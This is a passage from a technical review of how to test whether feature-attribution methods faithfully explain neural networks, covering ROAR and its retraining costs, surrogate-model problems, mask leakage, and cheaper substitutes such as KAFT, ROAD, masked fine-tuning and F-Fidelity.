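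Results on the Diabetes data suggest that recomputing the ranking can matter a great deal. For both models, the gradient and the gradient multiplied by the input beat random masking under Recursive ROAR but not under ROAR. The same was true of Integrated Gradients on RoBERTa. Diabetes records average about 2,200 tokens, and Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the many redundancies in such long texts.

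The choice of model can matter a lot. On SNLI, Integrated Gradients scored −13.9 with the BiLSTM, the lowest of four methods, and 56.7 with RoBERTa, the highest of three methods. The confidence intervals are far apart, so chance doesn't explain the reversal.

The negative score reflects only a small difference from random masking, however. The benchmark masks only one sentence of each pair, and the other predicts the label fairly well by itself. Masking the whole first sentence lowers the BiLSTM's performance from 78% to 67%, so a score of −13.9 means that the method did worse than random masking by at most about 1.5 points on average.

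Attention was among the best methods for the BiLSTM on every data set except SST. Earlier researchers had often judged attention unfaithful, sometimes because its scores correlated poorly with the gradient's. Madsen and colleagues object that the gradient may itself be unfaithful, so a low correlation is not evidence against attention.

They conclude that faithfulness depends on both the model and the task, and that people should test attribution methods on their own model and task instead of looking for one that is best overall. The table supports this, but it also has some consistent patterns. Integrated Gradients scored highest on both film-review data sets and lowest on Diabetes and all three bAbI tasks, whichever model they used. On RoBERTa, the gradient scored higher than the gradient multiplied by the input on all eight data sets, although several of those differences were within the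 margin of error.

### What the 10% step misses

Recursive ROAR can identify a redundant token only after it has masked a whole batch of tokens and trained a new model. RoBERTa takes at most 512 tokens of a hospital record as input, so each 10% step masks up to about 51. Suppose the original model relies on one mention of a drug and ignores four others. The first step masks that mention and 50 other tokens, which may have mattered very little, before the next model can show that a second mention is also useful.

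Madsen and colleagues checked the effect by masking one token per round. They stopped after ten tokens because each one requires another round of training. Masking fewer tokens, but choosing each with a fresh ranking, did more damage in the two RoBERTa cases they highlight:

| Method and data set | After one 10% step | After ten single-token steps |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, Diabetes | 65% (about 51 tokens masked) | 55% (10 tokens masked) |
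| Gradient, bAbI-3 | 65% (about 30 tokens masked) | 30% (10 tokens masked) |

They expect that continuing one token at a time until the end would raise faithfulness scores. A poor score with 10% steps may therefore still be due to redundancy, which is another reason to doubt that failing Recursive ROAR proves a method unfaithful.

Madsen and colleagues report that their main conclusions held with single-token steps, though some were less obvious. The order of the methods did change. With the BiLSTM, Integrated Gradients fell from best to worst on IMDB and rose from worst to one of the best on the bAbI tasks. The step size may not be the only cause. The single-token experiment removed at most ten tokens, less than 6% of an average IMDB review, so on that data set it ended before the main experiment's first deletion level.

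## What does a retrained model tell us about the original one?

An attribution method explains one trained network, but a ROAR score comes from other networks, trained later on different images. One reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper objected that people use attribution maps to learn how their existing model makes decisions (NeurIPS, 2019). ROAR trains many new models, so it doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the original model. NeurIPS accepted the paper after the reviewers discussed it "extensively and controversially", according to the decision letter.

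Shah and colleagues define precisely what retraining estimates. Let $A$ be a rule that picks which pixels of each image stay visible, and $M$ the set of all networks with a given architecture. The predictive power of the rule is the best accuracy that any of these networks could reach on the masked images:

$$\mathrm{PredPower}_M(A) = \sup_{f \in M} \Pr\big[f\big(x^{A(x)}\big) = y\big]$$

Here $x^{A(x)}$ is the masked image and $y$ is its correct label. The original network affects this quantity only through $A$, because its attributions determine which pixels stay. ROAR therefore measures whether the task requires the deleted pixels, but the original network may have relied on pixels that the task doesn't require.

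### A planted patch

The reviewer illustrated the problem with a data set called Decoy MNIST. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez built it for *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) by adding a grey 4 × 4 pixel square to a random corner of every MNIST digit. The shade of the square indicates the digit in the training images, from white for a 0 to dark grey for a 9, but is random in the test images.

On ordinary MNIST, a small network classified 98% of the training images and 96% of the test images correctly. On Decoy MNIST, the figures were 99.6% and 55%, so the network relied heavily on the square. Both the gradient and LIME revealed this, for example by showing that the square was responsible when the network mistook a 7 for a 3.

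Suppose we run ROAR on this network with a faithful attribution method, which ranks the square first. ROAR blanks out the square in every image, so the new networks have to learn the digits themselves, and they should reach about 96% accuracy. The table gives rough estimates for this and other deletions, based on Ross and colleagues' figures and the assumption that the shape of the holes reveals nothing about the digit.

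| Pixels deleted | What a new network can use | Accuracy if test shades match the digits | Accuracy if test shades are random |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | square and digit | near 100% | about 55% |
| The square | digit | about 96% | about 96% |
| The digit | square | near 100% | about 10% |
| The square and the digit | nothing | about 10% | about 10% |

When the test images have random shades, the faithful method does much worse than random deletion, and a method that misses the square completely gets the best possible score. When the shades match, the faithful method beats random deletion by only about 4 points, while a method that marks both the square and the digit beats random deletion by about 90.

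To score well in both cases, a method would have to mark the digit too, however little the network used it. That is the wrong incentive for anyone looking for a model's faults, because an engineer who sees only the square highlighted can tell that something is wrong. If the digit is highlighted too, the engineer might conclude that the network can read digits and trust it.

Hooker and colleagues' advice to blank out unused inputs before retraining doesn't help here. To follow it, the engineer would need to know which pixels the network ignores, which is what the attribution is supposed to show. Recursive ROAR would delete the square in an early round and the digit later, because a network trained without the square has to use the digit. Accuracy would then collapse, and the method would get a good score, but mostly for explaining the later networks.

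### What a fall in accuracy shows

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the model they evaluate is not the one that produced the attributions. But they argue that if accuracy drops, especially compared with random deletion, the deleted pixels were very likely informative to the original model too.

Shah and colleagues' definition makes it possible to check this reply. Let $f$ be the original network, with accuracy $A_0$ on intact images $x$ and $D_t$ on altered images $\tilde{x}$. If $f$ is right about an intact image and gives the same answer for the altered one, it is still right, so its accuracy can fall only where its answer changes. And since $f$ is itself one of the networks in $M$, $D_t$ can't exceed the best possible accuracy on the altered images, $P_t$. Therefore

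$$\Pr\big[f(\tilde{x}) \neq f(x)\big] \;\ge\; A_0 - D_t \;\ge\; A_0 - P_t$$

Unfamiliar holes can't explain the last difference, because even the network best adapted to the holes would lose that much accuracy.

For VarGrad applied to the gradient, deleting 90% of the pixels lowered ImageNet accuracy from 76.68% to 10.41%. If the retrained networks came close to the best possible accuracy, the original network needed something in the deleted pixels for at least 66% of the images. Hooker and colleagues' reply is therefore sound when accuracy falls sharply, but it applies to the deleted pixels as a group and doesn't show which of them mattered most.

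The inequality is much less useful when accuracy barely drops. On Decoy MNIST with matching shades, deleting the square lowers accuracy by about 4 points, which shows only that the original network depended on it for at least 4% of the images. But randomising the shade cut the original network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 55%, so its answer must have depended on the square for at least about 45% of the images.

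The same applies to the bad results on ImageNet. Deleting the 90% of pixels that the gradient ranked highest lowered the retrained networks' accuracy by only 9.93 points, so the new networks didn't need most of the information in those pixels. The original network may still have relied on them.

### Do retrained networks use the same features?

Shah and colleagues justify retraining by arguing that similar architectures tend to learn similar classifiers. If that were always true, we could use the new network in place of the old one.

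Another experiment by Ross and colleagues shows where this argument fails. They generated colour images of 5 × 5 pixels in two classes. In the first class, the four corners all had the same colour, and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the second class, neither was true. A network could therefore classify every image using either rule alone.

Networks trained from different random starts always learned the corner rule, as Shah and colleagues' argument predicts. When Ross and colleagues penalised large gradients at the corners during training, the network learned the top-row rule instead. When they penalised large gradients in both the corners and the top row, it did no better than guessing.

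Similar networks may well learn similar rules from the same data, but ROAR changes the data. If the attribution method is faithful, ROAR removes the features that the first network relied on most, which pushes the new network towards a different rule. Ross and colleagues used a repeated cycle of training, explaining and penalising to find the different rules that a data set allows, and suggested that the number of accurate models this produces is a rough measure of redundancy. Recursive ROAR works in a similar way, so it also tests which rules the data allow, as well as which rule one network uses.

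Jain and colleagues warn that conclusions drawn from a retrained surrogate might not hold for the original model. They describe ROAR as retraining with random pixels blacked out, which is milder than the real procedure. Random deletion would leave most of the square in Decoy MNIST visible, so a new network could still use it. Their objection is therefore stronger against the real procedure than against the one they describe.

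Experiments with LIME also suggest that explanations don't transfer completely between networks of the same type. For a ResNet retrained with half of the patches removed at random, the ranking made for that network was the best at changing its predictions, better than one made for a ResNet trained from a different random start.

Madsen and colleagues accept the limitation. They say that Recursive ROAR evaluates how faithful a method is for an architecture, not for one trained model, and that the confidence intervals indicate what to expect of a single model.

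Those intervals are too narrow for that purpose because they describe the average of five runs. If the scores are normally distributed, a 95% interval for one more run is $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, times as wide. The table applies this rough correction to two of their results.

| Method, model and data set | Average score | Interval for the average | Approximate interval for one further run |
|---|---|---|---|
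| Attention, BiLSTM, Anemia | 7.6 | 0.8 to 15.5 | −9 to 27 |
| Integrated Gradients, RoBERTa, SNLI | 56.7 | 55.6 to 57.7 | 54 to 59 |

The average score is a good guide to a single run on SNLI but not on Anemia, where one run could easily score below zero.

Averaging over many networks doesn't solve the problem of the planted patch either. If every network of a given type learned to use the patch, plain ROAR would give the faithful method a bad score each time.

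### True to the model or true to the data?

Researchers have had a similar dispute about Shapley values, which Kernel SHAP estimates. A Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order in which features can be added one at a time, so the calculation needs a rule for handling the features not yet added.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two such rules. The interventional rule fills in the unknown features without regard to the known ones, while the observational rule uses values that tend to occur with the known ones.

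Suppose a model outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.9, and both equal 1 in the case we want to explain. The interventional rule gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. Under the observational rule, learning $x_2$ first raises the expected output from 0 to 0.9, while learning it after $x_1$ adds nothing. The score for $x_2$ is the average of these two changes, 0.45, so it gets almost half the credit even though the model never uses it.

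Chen and colleagues found the same effect in health survey data on 25,535 people. Their linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years. The observational rule gave credit to body mass index, which was not in the model, because it correlates with the features that were. The interventional rule gave it none. Such credit can be useful because it might reveal that a model depends indirectly on a sensitive characteristic that its designers deliberately left out.

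They argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone whose loan application was rejected needs an explanation of the bank's own model. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, Chen and colleagues replaced applicants' features with average values, starting with those ranked highest. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This was bound to happen, because for a linear model the interventional score is

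$$\phi_i = \beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$$

where $\beta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_i$ its average. That is exactly how much the prediction changes when the average replaces the feature.

A biologist looking for genes that affect the response to a cancer drug, by contrast, uses the model only to learn about the disease. Chen and colleagues took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and the observational method gave some of the credit to the others.

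ROAR gives better scores to rankings that are true to the data. The earlier decision stump uses column A and ignores its exact copy, B. The observational rule gives both columns the same credit, so ROAR soon deletes both and the new stump has to guess. The interventional rule gives all the credit to A, which describes the original model correctly, but its ranking scores worse because the new stump can use B instead.

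*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) explicitly links Shapley values to retraining. If a model has learned the true probability of each label, its Shapley values under the observational rule describe how the information in the data relates to the labels. On drug consumption data with ten yes-or-no features, the paper compared these values with Shapley values calculated from the accuracies of retrained models. It concluded that the observational values indicate which features best predict the label.

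Both aims fall within the usual scope of explainable AI, which Haufe and colleagues describe as covering insight into models, their training data, individual inputs and how these interact.

### Questions about one deployed model

ROAR can help answer questions like the biologist's, about which parts of the input a certain type of network needs for a task. It is much less suited to auditing a model that a bank or hospital already uses.

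Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, say that a good test of faithfulness should, among other things, evaluate an explanation for a specific trained model and a single input. They conclude that retraining makes it impossible to comment on faithfulness to the deployed model. This goes slightly too far, because a large fall in accuracy shows that the original model needed some of the deleted features. But failure under ROAR is weak evidence that a method explains the deployed model poorly.

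The requirement about single inputs rules out ROAR for another reason. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* points out that ROAR concerns the features that matter to a model's accuracy, not to a specific prediction. The rejected loan applicant wants to know about one prediction, which may well be wrong.

Testing the original model without retraining is also flawed, because its response to missing features depends partly on its random starting weights and its designers' choices. Hase and colleagues therefore include inputs with randomly deleted features when training the model that will make the decisions, so that explanations can be tested on that same model, one at a time. This doesn't help with a model already in use, because further training would turn it into a different model.

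Changing a suspected feature directly can be more informative about an existing model than ROAR is. Ross and colleagues did this by randomising the shade of the square. The network had seen every shade in training, though not with every digit.

A similar test used a table of 100 rows that combined measurements of irises with measurements of breast tumours, so that a network could predict the label from either. Removing the four iris columns from the test data lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, which suggests that the network relied on them. The gradient method identified the iris columns as important, while LIME identified only one important column, a tumour measurement. The test distinguished between the two attribution methods on the original model, but it required knowing in advance which columns to remove.

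## What does retraining cost, and can it be avoided?

The number of networks that a ROAR experiment has to train is a product of four numbers:

$$\text{training runs} = \text{methods} \times \text{deletion levels} \times \text{repetitions} \times \text{data sets}$$

Hooker and colleagues produced 540 altered data sets for their 2019 paper. With five networks for each, that comes to 2,700 training runs.

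One such run, training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, took Jain and colleagues about 20 hours on four V100 graphics cards, or 80 card-hours. At that rate, testing one attribution method at five deletion levels, with five repetitions each, takes 25 runs and 2,000 card-hours. If a third of the 2,700 runs used ImageNet, those 900 runs would have taken 72,000 card-hours, or about eight years on one card. This estimate only indicates the scale, because the two groups used different hardware and training settings.

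Few research groups have the computing power for that much retraining. Khakzar and colleagues needed 120 runs per data set for their comparison, so they left out ImageNet. On ImageNet, 120 runs would have taken 100 days on the four cards that Jain and colleagues used.

ROAR also needs attributions for the whole training set, while a deletion test needs them only for test images. A gradient map takes one forward and backward pass through the network. Khakzar and colleagues put Integrated Gradients at 20 to 50 passes, and wrapping it in SmoothGrad with 15 noisy copies raises that to 300 to 750 passes per image. Jain and colleagues' training runs went through the images 90 times, so computing attributions for this combination takes about as much computation as three to eight training runs.

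ROAR computes the attributions once per method and reuses them at every level. Recursive ROAR recomputes them in every round, for every new model. In Madsen and colleagues' 2021 experiments, Integrated Gradients alone took about two thirds of the computing time. The rounds also have to run one after another, so they can't be split across machines to save time.

Researchers have proposed several ways to avoid most of this work. The table shows what each would need for eight methods, five deletion levels and five repetitions on one data set.

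| Approach | Training | Attributions needed for |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 200 full runs | all training and test inputs |
| Fine-tune only the last layer | 200 short runs | a tenth of the training inputs, all test inputs |
| Hide the holes and keep the original model | none | test inputs |
| Train one model on random deletions | 1 run, or 5 with repetitions | test inputs |
| Drop patches from a vision transformer | none | test inputs |

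### Fine-tuning the original network

Cai and colleagues also adapt a network to the altered images, but they start from the network under study instead of from random weights. Their test, keep and fine-tune (KAFT), works like keep-and-retrain but alters only a fifth of the training images and trains for fewer epochs (passes through the training data).

A second version, KAFT-C, goes further by using a tenth of the training images and changing only the network's last layer, which turns the internal features into class scores. Cai and colleagues reason that the frozen earlier layers should still extract useful features if the attribution method kept the right pixels, so the last layer only has to adjust to the altered features.

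Cai and colleagues say that KAFT-C is 100 times faster than keep-and-retrain. They calculated this figure rather than timing it, on the basis that training on a tenth of the data for a tenth of the epochs takes a hundredth of the work. But in their experiments KAFT-C always ran for 10 epochs, while full training ran for 30 on MNIST, 80 on CIFAR-10 and 300 on STL-10, so the same calculation gives speedups of 30, 80 and 300 times. The true speedup may be larger, since updating one layer takes less work than updating all of them.

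The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 when only the top-ranked tenth of the pixels remains. Higher is better for the method.

| Adaptation | Random | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 63.34% | 72.58% | 83.45% | 83.86% |
| KAFT | 42.17% | 46.35% | 62.52% | 69.99% |
| KAFT-C | 19.12% | 19.81% | 23.89% | 31.57% |

The methods rank in the same order in every row, and also did so on MNIST and STL-10. This is encouraging, but the comparison covers only three methods and a random control, and some of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

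The accuracies themselves fall sharply. With random deletion, the same pixels survive in all three rows, so lost information can't explain the drop from 63% to 19%. The frozen layers can't make use of images with so many pixels missing. The same happens on ImageNet. After random deletion of 90% of the pixels, retraining raised accuracy from 0.5% to 63.53% in Hooker and colleagues' study, while Cai and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached only 12.98% with a fine-tuned last layer. The networks differed, but on these figures KAFT-C recovers only about a fifth of what full retraining does.

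KAFT-C is therefore closer to the old deletion test than to ROAR, and part of any difference between two methods' scores may again come from how badly their holes disrupt the network. Cai and colleagues see freezing layers as an advantage because the network remains largely the one that the attributions explain. A test can't fully remove the disruption and also preserve the original network, because the more freely a network adapts to the holes, the less it resembles the original.

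Because the procedure takes little compute, Cai and colleagues could test six methods on ImageNet at nine deletion levels. Besides familiar methods, they tested Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients, which adds noise to the points along the path. The table shows KAFT-C results for a ResNet-50, which scored 76.13% on intact images, and for the transformer Swin-T, which scored 81.47%.

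| Ranking | ResNet-50, half kept | ResNet-50, tenth kept | Swin-T, half kept | Swin-T, tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 38.11% | 12.98% | 45.39% | 8.01% |
| Gradient | 32.43% | 13.06% | 43.26% | 7.35% |
| SmoothGrad | 31.85% | 18.08% | 42.01% | 27.32% |
| Input × Gradient | 43.40% | 15.60% | 50.33% | 9.17% |
| Integrated Gradients | 50.13% | 24.74% | 52.03% | 9.92% |
| Expected Gradients | 49.02% | 22.10% | 65.30% | 19.38% |
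| Smoothed Integrated Gradients | 56.09% | 35.61% | 68.54% | 42.92% |

Smoothed Integrated Gradients did best in every column. On Swin-T, adding noise raised the result for the top tenth from 9.92% to 42.92%. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the noise in effect averaging over many paths, so that the effects of different features no longer cancel on every path.

The verdict on SmoothGrad changed with the details of the test. It did worse than random selection on both networks when half of the pixels were kept, but better on both when a tenth were kept. It also did well when Cai and colleagues deleted the pixels with the largest absolute scores. One explanation is that the size of a smoothed gradient locates influential pixels, while its sign is a poor guide to which of them support the correct class.

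Like keep-and-retrain, KAFT and KAFT-C have the weakness that label information in the mask raises a method's score. A single layer on top of frozen features may pick up less of this information than a whole network would, but Cai and colleagues did not measure this.

### Hiding the holes well enough to skip retraining

If altered images looked like ordinary photographs, the original network could classify them without adaptation. Rong and colleagues built a test called ROAD (RemOve And Debias) on this idea. Without training any model, it fills deleted pixels from their neighbours, adds a little noise, and measures the original network's accuracy.

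To check whether retraining still made a difference, Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods on CIFAR-10 at each deletion level, once with retraining and once without. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of rankings.

| Fill | Most-relevant-first | Least-relevant-first |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Neighbours plus noise | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Retraining changed the order of the methods almost completely when deleted pixels were filled with the mean colour, but very little when they were filled from their neighbours. Rong and colleagues concluded that with neighbour filling, retraining was no longer worth doing. The table below gives the time each version took to evaluate Integrated Gradients on a single graphics card.

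| Test | Time |
|---|---|
| ROAR, mean colour | 3,903 seconds |
| Retraining with neighbour filling | 4,686 seconds |
| Deletion test, mean colour | 18 seconds |
| ROAD | 33 seconds |

ROAD took less than 1% of the time that ROAR did. It took only 15 seconds longer than the plain deletion test, mostly because it solves equations for the missing pixels.

These correlations compare ROAD with retraining on the same neighbour-filled images, not with the original ROAR. Changing the fill reorders the methods even when the networks are retrained, so ROAD can't be used to estimate ROAR scores without retraining. It instead approximates retraining with the neighbour fill, which Rong and colleagues consider a better benchmark.

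High agreement between the two versions also can't reveal a fault they share. Both use the same filled images, so a method that gains an unfair advantage from the shape of its deletions may do so with or without retraining. Such a fault is plausible because Song and colleagues found that blurring an attribution map still improved its score under retraining with neighbour filling.

The method also depends on the fill being convincing. CIFAR-10 pictures are tiny and their neighbouring pixels are closely correlated, but filling a large hole in a large photograph leaves a blurry patch that the original network has never learned to handle. Rong and colleagues say their results on the larger photographs of Food 101 support those on CIFAR-10. They trained more than 1,000 networks from scratch for the Food 101 experiments, which helps explain why a test that trains none is attractive despite these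 doubts.

### Preparing a language model for missing words

Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing features before testing explanations. Hase and colleagues did this with a fixed number of deleted tokens. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues extended the method to any number of deleted tokens and called it masked fine-tuning.

When they fine-tune a language model for a task, they leave half of each batch of training texts intact. For each text in the other half, they draw a random masking rate between 0% and 100% and replace that share of the tokens, chosen at random, with the mask token. The intact half preserves the model's normal performance, and the masked half teaches it to make sensible predictions when tokens are missing. Because the masked positions are random, they carry no information about the label.

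Madsen and colleagues evaluate the same finished model that people use, so they don't have to draw conclusions from a surrogate. They then test an attribution method as in Recursive ROAR, computing new scores after masking each tenth of the tokens, but without training new models. They need attributions only for the test set. The extra computation is in fine-tuning, which takes up to about twice as many epochs as usual.

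Madsen and colleagues tried this on 16 data sets with two sizes of RoBERTa, and ran several checks before trusting the results:

- Accuracy on intact texts did not fall. Training only on masked texts did lower it, so the intact half of each batch is necessary. The larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn two of the artificial bAbI tasks, in up to three of five runs.
- With every token masked, a model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, a clear sign that the masks disrupted them. Models with masked fine-tuning reached the expected level.
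- A statistical test looked for unusual activity inside the model.

The statistical test, called MaSF, checks whether texts masked by an attribution method are still unfamiliar to the model. They might be, because the model learns from random masking and an attribution method chooses what to mask deliberately. MaSF records the distribution of each of the model's internal values over randomly masked texts. It then measures how extreme these values are for texts masked by an attribution method and combines the results into one probability. A probability below 5% counts as a sign of distribution shift.

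Models with ordinary fine-tuning often failed this test, while those with masked fine-tuning passed in almost all cases. The exceptions were at 100% masking on a few data sets, which Madsen and colleagues attribute to the small number of fully masked texts in the reference data. A pass means that MaSF detected no difference, which doesn't prove that the inputs are familiar to the model. A pass is still more evidence than ROAR provides, because Hooker and colleagues did not test its assumption that retraining removes the distribution shift.

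The table compares the results with those from Recursive ROAR, using the same summary score, in which random masking gets 0.

| Attribution method | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | SST-2, masked fine-tuning | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2, masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 26.1% | 40.4% | 57.8% | 96.3% |
| Input × Gradient, magnitude | 18.6% | 23.5% | 48.1% | 92.0% |
| Integrated Gradients, magnitude | 32.9% | 45.3% | 42.0% | 98.3% |
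| Integrated Gradients, signed | – | 105.6% | – | 136.3% |
| Leave-one-out, signed | – | 171.3% | – | 136.0% |
| Beam search | – | 187.3% | – | 139.2% |

Leave-one-out masks one token at a time and records how the prediction changes. Methods like this depend on how the model responds to masks, so they should benefit most from masked fine-tuning, and they did perform best.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that masked fine-tuning makes attribution methods more faithful, but they call the comparison with Recursive ROAR imperfect. Both the models and the tests differ. Recursive ROAR lets the model learn to use other words after each deletion, and its masks can leak the label. Both effects keep accuracy up and lower a method's score. The same attributions could therefore score higher under the new test.

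Scores can exceed 100% because the scale treats performance with every token masked as the lowest possible. A signed method can push performance below that level by masking only the words that support the correct answer. If a review reads "slow in places but wonderful", masking "wonderful" leaves a text that looks negative, and the model will confidently give the wrong answer. With everything masked, it would be right some of the time.

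Beam search looks for the masking order that lowers performance most, so it optimises the test score directly. This is practical only because the test now takes so little compute. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who show that an order optimised to change a prediction as much as possible can stop reflecting how the model behaves. A high score for beam search may therefore show only that it is good at the test, and not that it explains the model well.

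### Removing a tenth of the input at a time

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) proposes a test for images, time series and text that combines random deletion during training with a limit on how much it deletes later.

1. Copy the original model.
2. Fine-tune the copy on training inputs with up to 10% of their features removed at random.
3. For each test input, compute the attributions and take the *s* highest-ranked features.
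4. Remove a random half of those features, but never more than 10% of the whole input.
5. Repeat step 4 fifty times and average the fall in accuracy.
6. Do the same with the features outside the top *s*.

If the input has $n$ features, the number removed in step 4 is

$$\min(0.5\,s,\; 0.1\,n)$$

For an image with 1,000 pixels, the test removes 50 of the top 100 pixels when $s$ is 100. When $s$ is 400, half would be 200, which is over the limit, so the test removes 100 of the top 400. With a good method, accuracy falls a lot in step 5 and only a little in step 6.

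The limit keeps the altered inputs close to what the copy has learned to handle. An ordinary ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, fell from 73.23% accuracy to 41.81% when a random tenth of each image was missing. The fine-tuned copy scored 73.10% on intact images and 72.97% with a tenth missing. When Zheng and colleagues removed larger shares during fine-tuning, the copies tolerated more removal, but their predictions matched the original network's less often, so a higher limit would bring back the surrogate problem.

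One fine-tuned copy serves every attribution method. Zheng and colleagues timed both tests on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, with two methods:

| | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions for training images | 1,368 seconds | none |
| Training or fine-tuning | 5,772 seconds | 2,925 seconds |
| Evaluation | 238 seconds | 1,101 seconds |
| Total | 7,378 seconds | 4,026 seconds |

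The time saving looks modest because the ROAR column includes only one retraining per method. Five deletion levels with five repetitions each would need 25 retrainings, or about 20 hours per method. F-Fidelity's advantage also grows with the number of methods, since each extra method adds only about 550 seconds. Reducing the fifty repetitions to ten cuts that to 180 seconds.

### Can the tests put damaged explanations in order?

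Zheng and colleagues also devised a way to check the tests. They took an attribution map from an established method and mixed in increasing amounts of random noise, producing six versions from intact to most noisy. If the original map is any good, more noise should make it worse, so the correct order is known in advance. They then checked whether each test could recover that order.

In the table, 1 means a test ranked the six versions in the correct order, and −1 means it ranked them in reverse. All figures are for deleting the most relevant features and are averaged over 19 explanation sizes. LayerCAM is a method related to Grad-CAM.

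| Data set and network | Map with added noise | Deletion test | ROAR | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | 0.60 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | LayerCAM | −0.77 | −0.98 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-100, transformer | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
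| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet | Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, transformer | SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.82 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

ROAR failed badly on Grad-CAM and LayerCAM. On CIFAR-100, it ranked the versions of the maps in almost exactly reverse order, placing a map full of noise above the original. On Tiny-ImageNet, the deletion test ranked them nearly correctly without retraining, but retraining reversed the order.

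Zheng and colleagues suggest mask leakage as a cause, along with possible problems in training the new networks. Leakage also fits their result from keeping the most relevant features and removing the rest, where ROAR's version of the test gave a perfect 1.00 in all seven cases. If the outline of an intact map reveals the label, accuracy will be higher for that map whether the network sees the features inside the outline or those outside it. The intact map then looks bad when its top features are deleted and good when they are kept, as happened here. But leakage can't explain why the deletion test also reversed the order on CIFAR-100, since the original network had no chance to learn from the masks. There, scattered specks from the noisy maps may have disrupted the network more than compact holes did.

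These failures are hard to reconcile with earlier studies in which Grad-CAM did well under ROAR, including one on CIFAR-10. The networks, data and implementations all differ, and nobody has identified the reason. Until someone does, the table is strong evidence that ROAR can fail on compact maps, but not that it usually does.

F-Fidelity came out best, but its perfect scores deserve some caution. The six versions differ only in noise, which is easier to detect than a difference between two unrelated methods. R-Fidelity, an earlier test that removes random samples of the top features without fine-tuning the model, also scored 1.00 in five of the seven cases, so this comparison shows no benefit from fine-tuning in those cases. The random sampling may help because it breaks up compact holes into scattered ones, which makes differences in shape between two methods matter less, though Zheng and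 colleagues don't discuss this.

Fine-tuning mattered even less for text. On film reviews and yes-or-no questions, the plain deletion test ordered the noisy versions about as well as F-Fidelity did. A small text model lost less than 3 points of accuracy without 10% of its input, so there was little distribution shift to correct. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how much random deletions reduce accuracy, and using the simpler test if the drop is small.

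F-Fidelity can also estimate how many features matter. Suppose exactly 200 of an image's 1,000 pixels are important and the attribution method ranks them all at the top. If $s$ is 200, all 100 removed pixels are important, but if $s$ is 400, only about 50 are, so accuracy falls less. As $s$ grows, the fall in accuracy gets larger, then shrinks once the sample includes unimportant pixels. Zheng and colleagues proved this under simplified assumptions and found a similar pattern, with less sharp turning points, on coloured digits that filled a known share of each image.

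The drawback is that F-Fidelity never removes more than a tenth of the input. It can show that the top-ranked half of an image matters more on average than the bottom-ranked half, but not what happens when the entire top-ranked half is removed. If an image contains several copies of the same clue, removing a random tenth will rarely delete them all, so every copy may look unimportant.

### Leaving patches out

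Jain and colleagues used a vision transformer, which needs no fill value because they can leave patches out of its input. The model cuts an image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels and records the position of each one, so the remaining patches keep their places in the image.

Retraining hardly changed how this transformer responded to missing patches, so Jain and colleagues concluded that it was unnecessary. Skipping retraining saves about 80 card-hours per ImageNet training run. It also avoids creating a new model that could learn the label from the pattern of missing patches.

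Jain and colleagues tested the approach on a second task, using 21,634 photographs that contained people. They removed the people and checked whether each model still listed the same other objects. The transformer's lists changed less than those of a ResNet whose images had regions blacked out. In the ImageNet experiments, leaving patches out of the transformer's input also worked better than blacking them out.

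This solution works only for models that accept a set of patches, so it can't test an explanation of an existing ResNet. It also can't remove part of a patch, so when a region covers only part of one, Jain and colleagues remove the whole patch. ROAR deletes single pixels, and if it deleted a random 10% of them, the chance that a given patch of 256 pixels would lose none is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. Researchers would therefore have to add up a method's scores within each patch before ranking, and the test couldn't show whether a map is right about detail finer than a patch.

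Part of the evidence that retraining is unnecessary is a deletion test by Jain and colleagues, in which patches were ranked by LIME. The transformer's results were much the same before and after retraining, but it was retrained with patches removed at random. They did not retrain it on deletions chosen by an attribution method, as ROAR does, so they did not test whether the ranking of methods would stay the same.

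### Do the substitutes agree with one another?

None of these studies compared its substitute for full retraining with another study's on the same networks and images. Zheng and colleagues compared F-Fidelity with ROAR and the deletion test but not with ROAD, and Cai and colleagues compared their fine-tuning tests only with full retraining. A researcher choosing among the substitutes therefore has no direct measurement of how often their results would differ.

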